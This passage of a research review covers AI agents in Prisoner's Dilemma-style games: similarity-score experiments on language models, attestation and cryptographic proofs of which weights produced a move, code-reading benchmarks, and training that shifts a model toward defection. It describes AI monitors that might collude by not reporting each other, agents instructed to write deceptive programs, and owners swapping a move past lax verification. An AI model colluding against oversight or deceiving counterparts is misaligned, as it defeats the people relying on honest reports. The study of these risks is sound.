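| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and behavioural signals, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they cycle and both players cooperate about a fifth of the time. Programs that require certainty cooperate only under full transparency.

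These figures come from eight small programs and one rule for acting on beliefs, so they can't be applied to neural networks. The single thresholds also depend on the assumption about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency.

Duclaux and colleagues would often like to prevent this cooperation. Their concern is AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work, where mutual cooperation means that neither reports the other. A designer who wants honest reports would keep the systems' knowledge of each other below the threshold, while a designer who wants them to keep agreements would increase that knowledge.

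### Telling language models how similar they are

Language models already interact with other models from the same family, and their instructions can include a statement about how similar the other model is. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested nine models on a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model that "the other agent's decision-making is X% similar to yours", with X from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and that both agents were trying to maximise their own points. They collected ten answers for each value of X.

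When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When they gave a similarity score, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, first reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. With ten answers, a rate of 70% has an error of about 15 percentage points, so the height of that peak is uncertain, but chance does not explain the fall to zero. In one answer at 100%, Claude argued that two identical reasoners would both see that defecting is better whatever the other does, and would both defect.

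Kundu and colleagues chose the models partly to keep costs down and did not include the strongest models of 2026. The results also depended on the wording of the instructions. When they gave the percentage by which the agents differed, Gemma cooperated only at 0% and Claude always defected.

### When a score justifies cooperating

Kundu and colleagues propose an equilibrium concept that describes how many of the models reasoned. Suppose both players follow strategy s, and one of them considers switching to s′. In a Nash equilibrium, she assumes that the other player keeps to s. In a similarity equilibrium, she assumes that the other player makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise keeps to s. The pair (s, s) is a b-similarity equilibrium if no switch would then raise her expected payoff:

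u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b s′ + (1 − b) s) for every s′.

Here b s′ + (1 − b) s means playing s′ with probability b and s otherwise. If b is 0, the condition is the ordinary one for a Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the players must use the strategy that is best when both use it.

With the payoffs used so far, suppose both players defect and get 0. A player who switches to cooperating gets 2 with probability b and −1 otherwise. Her expected payoff is 3b − 1, so she gains by switching if b is above one third. Now suppose both cooperate and get 2. A player who switches to defecting gets 0 with probability b and 3 otherwise. Her expected payoff is 3 − 3b, which is more than 2 if b is below one third. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only if the similarity b is at least one third, and above one third it is the only symmetric equilibrium.

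An FDT agent that was unsure whether its twin ran the same function also cooperated when the probability was above one third. EDT's calculation for near-copies instead used the probability q that the two moves match, which had to be above two thirds. The difference matters when an agent has only a score, such as 60%. If the score means that the other player follows the agent's reasoning 60% of the time and otherwise keeps to what it was doing, cooperating is better. If it means that the moves match 60% of the time, defecting is better, because cooperating is worth 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 and defecting is worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The models' answers also differed on this. The most common assumption was that a player who did not copy the model would defect, but in a few answers that player would do the opposite of whatever the model did.

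The theoretical threshold for the payoffs in the experiments was 50%, so the six models that switched were somewhat late. But they responded to changes in the payoffs as the theory predicts. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperation, the theoretical threshold fell to 20% in one version and 10% in another. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost always once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%.

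The concept describes behaviour but does not settle the dispute with causal theorists, who would defect at every score. Such an equilibrium also does not exist in some symmetric games with three actions when b is strictly between 0 and 1, although it always exists in games with two players and two actions, like this one.

### Scores that mean nothing

A score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about what the other player will do in the game. To test whether models notice this, Kundu and colleagues told them where the score supposedly came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, personality tests and expert exam questions, as well as sequences of coin tosses and die rolls unrelated to either model. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when a high score came from random noise. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the noise differently from the other sources, but they still cooperated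 about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it produced a score of 100%.

The researchers then calculated real similarity scores from how often pairs of models gave the same answers. With scores from moral dilemmas or personality tests, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperating. With scores from the expert exam, on which their answers differed widely, they almost always defected. When the models read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high scores even on that exam.

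None of these scores would protect a model from an opponent that set out to exploit it. The opponent's owner can train it to defect in this game without changing its answers to moral dilemmas. The score stays the same, so the other model still cooperates and the defector gets the larger payoff. If both owners can make such a change undetected, cooperation based on the score is not an equilibrium. The signal that Oesterheld and colleagues gave their networks was harder to fool because it compared what the policies did in the game.

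### Checking which weights are running

Even a reader who fully understood a network would need to know that the same network was making the move, because its owner could publish one set of weights and run another.

If the weights are public, a checker can run the network again on the same input and compare the results. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that this works when the checker has the weights, the full input and the owner's random seed. In a bargaining game, the owner may not want to reveal the full input, which could include instructions about the lowest offer to accept.

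Hardware attestation can keep the input private. The network runs inside a trusted execution environment, an area of encrypted memory that the machine's operator can neither read nor alter. The chip signs a measurement of the software it loaded, and the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains how to extend this to the weights. The server software is open source, so the reader can check what it does. It computes a hash of the weights it has loaded and adds the hash to the signed evidence. The hash is a short fingerprint that would change if any of the weights changed. The reader computes the hash of the published weights and compares the two.

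This can already be done with little slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that running language models in this protected mode reduced throughput by about 1–3% when they configured the software well, and by 30–40% with standard software. They measured only speed and assumed the mode was secure. In *EnclaveX* (2026), one complete attestation of a processor and its GPU took about 1.18 seconds. As Song points out, the reader must still rely on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels such as timing.

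Cryptographic proofs of inference do not require trust in a manufacturer. The owner publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then attaches to each output a proof that the committed weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without running the network, but producing one is slow:

- In 2025, *VeriLoRA* (2025) reported that committing to the weights took 156 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 554 seconds for one with 13 billion.
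- A full proof of one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).
- On 32 processor threads, a proof for GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, took 526 seconds for only 16 tokens of text in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026).

Lighter methods take far less time. *Towards Verifiable AI* also describes a method that commits to all the intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only those along one path through the network. The reader can check them in about 12 milliseconds. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its method added about 1% to a ten-second run of a model with 13 billion parameters.

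Song's own system also checks a random sample of the computation, and its commitment covers the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each token as well as the weights. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. The system is meant to catch companies that secretly run a cheaper model, so its default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation and just under half of the generated tokens.

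In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that tolerance could let a network's owner change its move undetected. The move may be one word at the end of a long response, so the owner could run the right network in full and then replace "cooperate" with "defect". Song explicitly says that the system is not guaranteed to catch such small changes. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work, and a one-word change could still go undetected. A game could instead require the network to output only its move, with no hidden reasoning, so that replacing the move would change the whole response.

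Attested hardware can certify the move directly. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an attestation that ties together the weights, the inputs, the system prompt and the output. The attestation has to include the prompt because the same weights can cooperate under one prompt and defect under another. In a program game, the player's program therefore consists of the weights, the prompt and any other code that affects the move.

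## Language models that read strategies and reason about decision theory

An attestation can prove which network made a move, but an agent that wants to cooperate safely has to know in advance what its opponent will do. Proof search and simulation can determine this exactly for some opponents and not at all for others. A language model can predict what almost any opponent will do from its code or a written description of its strategy, but the prediction will sometimes be wrong, and an opponent may try to mislead the model.

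### Judging a program by its code

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces SPARC, a benchmark built from 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. The correct answers come from running each strategy.

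The researchers tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, with 87.6% on the original code. A program's name or comments can reveal what it does, so the researchers also removed the comments and replaced the class names with meaningless ones. o4-mini then scored 88.0%, and it still scored 84.2% when every other name was replaced with a random string as well. Weaker models had to write out their reasoning to do well. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40.2% to 79.7% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Programs that use random numbers were harder to classify. Newer models have overtaken all twelve, so current models can probably do at least this well.

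SPARC's question is the same one TitForTatBot's decision depends on, so a program that relied on the answer would be just as exploitable. An opponent could exploit it by cooperating with unconditional cooperators and defecting against everyone else. Running the code also answers this question. A model's judgement would be more valuable when two programs each try to simulate the other, because running them might never finish, but SPARC does not include such pairs.

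Cooperation can be stable even when the model reading the strategies is fairly inaccurate. Suppose a program asks a model whether the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if the answer is yes. The model mistakes a cooperator for a defector with probability m, and a defector for a cooperator with probability f. With the payoffs used so far, two such programs earn 2(1 − m) each, while a player who switches to constant defection earns 3f. If both error rates are 12%, the programs earn 1.76 each and a defector earns 0.36. With m still at 12%, defecting earns more only when f is above about 59%.

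But a player who switches can choose which program to submit, and will look for one that the model misreads. The programmers who wrote SPARC's strategies were not trying to fool a reader, so its scores are weak evidence of how large f would be for code written to deceive.

### Ten rounds of rewriting

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had two agents write programs for each other to read. Both agents ran on Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025. Before each of ten rounds, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a new strategy in words and turned it into Python. The two new programs then received each other's code and played a game of ten moves. The game was either the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and a player loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of her colour.

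The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round, and much less after that. The agents still took that code into account, since only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. The model read the opponent's code between rounds, then wrote a program that responded to the opponent's moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which work when a program can observe its opponent for ten moves. A one-shot game would have been a harder test of whether programs can use each other's code.

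The researchers gave each agent one of three aims: to maximise its own score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to deceive whenever it helped. Only the agents told to deceive often wrote programs designed mainly to mislead a reader, according to GPT-4o's classifications. These agents did not score much higher than their opponents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated how a population would change if agent types with above-average scores became more common. In the Coin Game, the purely self-interested agents took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. The scores were averages from ten runs of a single model, but in those runs readable code was not enough to eliminate deception.

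### Strategies in plain language

If a program only sends its opponent's code to a model and acts on the summary, the players could submit descriptions of their strategies instead of code. Michael Glass designed *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* around this idea. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally with the recipient or takes them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and applies the dictator's strategy to the recipient's. Every strategy plays both roles against every other strategy, and also plays itself.

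A player's utility from an amount v is ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing lowers the dictator's utility by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. When two strategies play each other in both roles, they are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which sharing is cooperating.

| Strategy | Shares if the recipient | Takes from | Strategies sharing with it (of 9) | Score |
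|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | would share with Mirror | Selfish | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperates, but not too generously | Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability, Intelligence, Generous, Selfish | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | would share with an unconditional cooperator | Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | has a norm of reciprocity | Generous, Selfish | 7 | 56.30 |
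| Anti-exploiter | seems kind or cooperative | Selfish | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | would share with its own copies | Selfish | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | decides in a way that depends on the other player | Generous, Selfish | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | is anyone | Nobody | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | (never shares) | Everyone | 1 | 40.43 |

Conditional sharing does well because receiving one share offsets the loss from giving about five. For each of the bottom six strategies, but none of the top three, another strategy does at least as well against every entry and better against some.

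Cooperation coalition and Chivalry take from each other, although both share with Mirror and take from Selfish. The coalition punishes Generous for supporting defectors, while Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from Generous. Glass also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread quickly. About 80% of random starting mixes ended with equal shares of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator. In the rest, Chivalry survived, as did Generous, which Chivalry protected.

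These results depend on payoffs having diminishing returns. If every unit were worth the same, sharing would make the dictator lose 30 and the recipient gain 30, so mutual sharing would be no better than mutual taking. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, a player who cooperates gives the other player three times what they give up. At that ratio, a population that starts with equal shares of all nine strategies still ends up split equally among the same three.

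Glass had two other models judge all 81 pairings again. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Opus on 78. The disputed cases were borderline, such as whether Anti-exploiter counts as supporting defectors. The agreement is good, but the nine documents total only about 500 words, and the rules banned secret signals between strategies. Fable 5's safety filters also unexpectedly blocked eight rounds involving Chivalry's harmless document, so another Claude model judged them.

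### What takes the place of proof

When Mirror meets its own copy, its rule allows both mutual sharing and mutual taking. FairBot cooperates with its own copy because of Löb's theorem, and GroundedFairBot does so because it has a small chance of cooperating outright. In Glass's game, the interpreter chooses between the two outcomes. To apply Mirror to Universalizability, Claude had to work out how two Mirrors would treat each other, and it decided they would share, partly by comparing them to tit for tat. Glass acknowledges that logic does not force this answer and credits it to the interpreter rather than to the strategies.

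The players cannot get conflicting answers here, because the same model decides for both. If each player used its own model, one might resolve the loop as sharing and the other as taking, and the player that shared would be exploited. Proof protects FairBot against this, but a player that relies on judgement has to estimate how the other player's model will read the same text.

A language model can handle differences in wording that defeat CliqueBot, because rewording a document usually doesn't change how the model interprets it. Nobody has to find a proof, either. But a strategy can still lose 3.43 when a dictator misreads it and takes instead of sharing. That is about five times what it loses by mistakenly sharing with someone, so people who write strategies have a strong reason to write them clearly.

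A strategy document cannot misrepresent how its player will act, because the interpreter carries out whatever the document says. This is the game's most generous assumption. A network's owner could publish a description that the network does not follow, and a reader would then have to investigate the network itself.

Glass argues that the game rewards FDT over CDT, because a dictator who considered only the causal effects of each decision would always take. This is true of a dictator who decides during play, but the players in this game write their strategies in advance. Like the designer of a program, an author who follows CDT would submit a conditional strategy if she expected to meet other conditional strategies.

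### Playing against a copy

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, 2026) tested whether models can coordinate with copies of themselves without communicating. They gave 13 models one-shot games and told each model only that the other player was the same model. A pair scores 0 if it does as well as in the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 for the best joint outcome, and −1 for the worst joint outcome.

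Knowing about the copy helped when both players should do the same thing. In five of the seven types of two-player game, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, which included the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of the other eleven models, all open-weight with at most 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

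In games where the players should choose different actions, several open-weight models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to pick the same action. Larger open-weight models were no better at this than smaller ones. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a signal to break the tie.

Copies with identical inputs choose different actions with probability at most one half, because if each independently picks the first of two actions with probability p, their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p). They can do better only if something distinguishes them, such as being called player 1 and player 2, and their shared policy assigns a different action to each label. UDT 1.1 solves such problems this way. GPT-5.6 Luna's high score in these games suggests that it found a difference to use, perhaps each player's place in the payoff table.

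Larger groups did worse. When teams of two or three copies played with three possible actions, nearly all the models scored below zero in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues did not run Gemini or GPT-5.6 on the team games because of cost.

### What models know and what they prefer

DTBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research, measures how well language models understand decision theory, which is different from how well they play against a copy. It does this with 407 multiple-choice questions about predictors and copies, each with a correct answer. Another 130 questions cover attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no agreed answers.

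One sample question in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* is whether someone about to face Transparent Newcomb should buy a sleep mask. An EDT agent takes both boxes if it sees the money but only one if it doesn't, so the question tests whether a model understands why an agent might pay to avoid information.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the questions with correct answers right, missing about eight of 407. That is close to the highest score the benchmark can measure. Random guessing scores 40% on these questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

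Models that score higher on these questions also tend to reject CDT on the attitude questions. The correlation between capability and rejecting CDT is 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's and 0.80 across all developers. Better reasoners may see that CDT is mistaken. A gradual change in training could also have produced the pattern among Anthropic's main models, where rejection of CDT is just as strongly correlated with release date. Newer Claude models may, for instance, have learned from more text by people who favour FDT. A third possibility is that all models lean towards EDT and better ones recognise its answers more reliably. However, general capability still predicted a model's attitudes after controlling for how well it understood each scenario, which counts against this explanation.

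When asked to name the correct decision theory, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. DTBench can't confirm that they follow it, because FDT and EDT give the same answer to almost all its questions. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, members of the DTBench team said they had included only a few cases where the two differ, such as XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. They plan to measure updatelessness separately.

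Answers to some attitude questions also depend on more than a model's view of decision theory. In one question, a programmer asks her AI assistant whether it has any concerns about a learning program, and the assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT. The model must say whether the assistant has to warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no every time, which counts as the CDT answer, but a model could answer no because it thinks the matter is too small to mention.

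### How training can teach CDT

Later training can change a model's attitudes. In 2026 researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 one-shot dilemmas against a copy of itself. Some were stories about rival shopkeepers or climbers, while others asked for a haiku or a number and awarded points for a hidden property of the answer. None of them used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory". In many of them, each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other player got −1. In others, the lone defector got 10.

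Each training step worked as follows:

1. The model answered the same prompt 16 times.
2. Each answer received a grade, which was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15.
3. Training made answers with above-average grades more likely and answers with below-average grades less likely.

Suppose 14 of the answers cooperate and two defect. A cooperating answer meets 13 cooperators and two defectors, so its grade is (13 − 2)/15, or about 0.73. A defecting answer meets 14 cooperators and one defector, so its grade is 28/15, or about 1.87. With these payoffs, a defector's grade is 17/15 higher than a cooperator's for any mix of the two. Training therefore pushes the model towards defection, even though all 16 answers would get a grade of 1 if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected.

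The grade compares answers while holding the other answers fixed, which is how CDT evaluates an act. Sixteen samples from one model differ only by chance, so if one happens to defect, that does not change what the others do. For the same reason, an agent that explores at random against an imitator learns to defect. Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in settings like this, a broad class of learning agents that explore enough can settle only on behaviour that is acceptable under CDT.

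Training changed Kimi's answers about decision theory as well as its moves. In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory after 70 steps as it was before training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from agreeing with EDT to agreeing with CDT and two switched the other way, a net shift of about a third of the answers that had agreed only with EDT.

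The researchers chose the set-up to make this effect easy to observe, so its size is weak evidence about ordinary training. Companies are unlikely to train models on such pure twin dilemmas, and the pressure towards CDT would probably be weaker and noisier in realistic tasks with several agents. However, training on those tasks could involve far more than 70 steps.

A model that always cooperated with its copies would be immune, because 16 identical answers get identical grades and leave training nothing to reinforce. But this protection depends on the payoffs. Suppose a lone defector gets 4 instead of 2. If every copy cooperates with probability p, each copy's expected payoff is p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − 2p², which is highest when p is three quarters. Even a model that chose the best policy for all its copies would then sometimes defect, and training would reward those defections. One suggested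 remedy is to give the model an external source of random numbers, so that it could follow the same rule in every sample and use the random number to choose its move.

### Endorsing FDT without computing it

A model that names FDT as its favourite theory may not apply it. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a member of the DTBench team counted 13 questions where Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT's answer, even though the researcher thinks FDT gives the same one. One has the same structure as a version of the smoking lesion problem in which an agent following either EDT or FDT would smoke. Opus 4.7 chose the answer that corresponds to not smoking.

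An informal test in early 2026 showed how a model can follow a theory's reputation instead of its formula. Seven leading models all took one box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then reduced the $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001, or about $1,010, so both EDT and FDT recommend taking both. DeepSeek V3.2 made this calculation and switched to two boxes, but Grok 4 calculated nearly the same figures and still took one.

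The wording of a question also affects how models answer. In another informal test, a Claude Fable model took both boxes by default, but took one when prompted to set aside the consensus of philosophers. After its training, Kimi K2.6 answered 18 times out of 20 that cooperating with a twin is irrational, an answer it had never given before training. Yet when asked whether the web forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered no all 20 times, often after concluding that cooperation is rational.

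Even a perfectly consistent model would need information about how its move is related to its copy's. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two copies with the same weights and prompt can give different answers. Suppose the copy cooperates with probability a if the model cooperates, and with probability b if the model defects. With the payoffs used so far, EDT recommends cooperation when a − b is above one third.

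If the model is sure that it always makes the same move but does not know which, a − b is 1 and it should cooperate. If it knows from tests that it cooperates exactly 70% of the time, its own move is no evidence about its copy's move, so a − b is 0 and it should defect. If it considers every rate of cooperation between 0 and 1 equally likely, a is two thirds and b is one third, and it has no reason to prefer either move. The right answer under EDT therefore depends on how well the model knows its own habits, and most prompts do not say how well it does.

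FDT's answer depends on what counts as the function. If the function's output is the model's probability of cooperating, both copies share that output, and FDT recommends setting it to 1. If the function's input includes the random numbers used to pick each word, copies with different random numbers compute the function on different inputs. FDT can then recommend cooperation only if its graph has an arrow from one output to the other, and it has no rule for drawing one.
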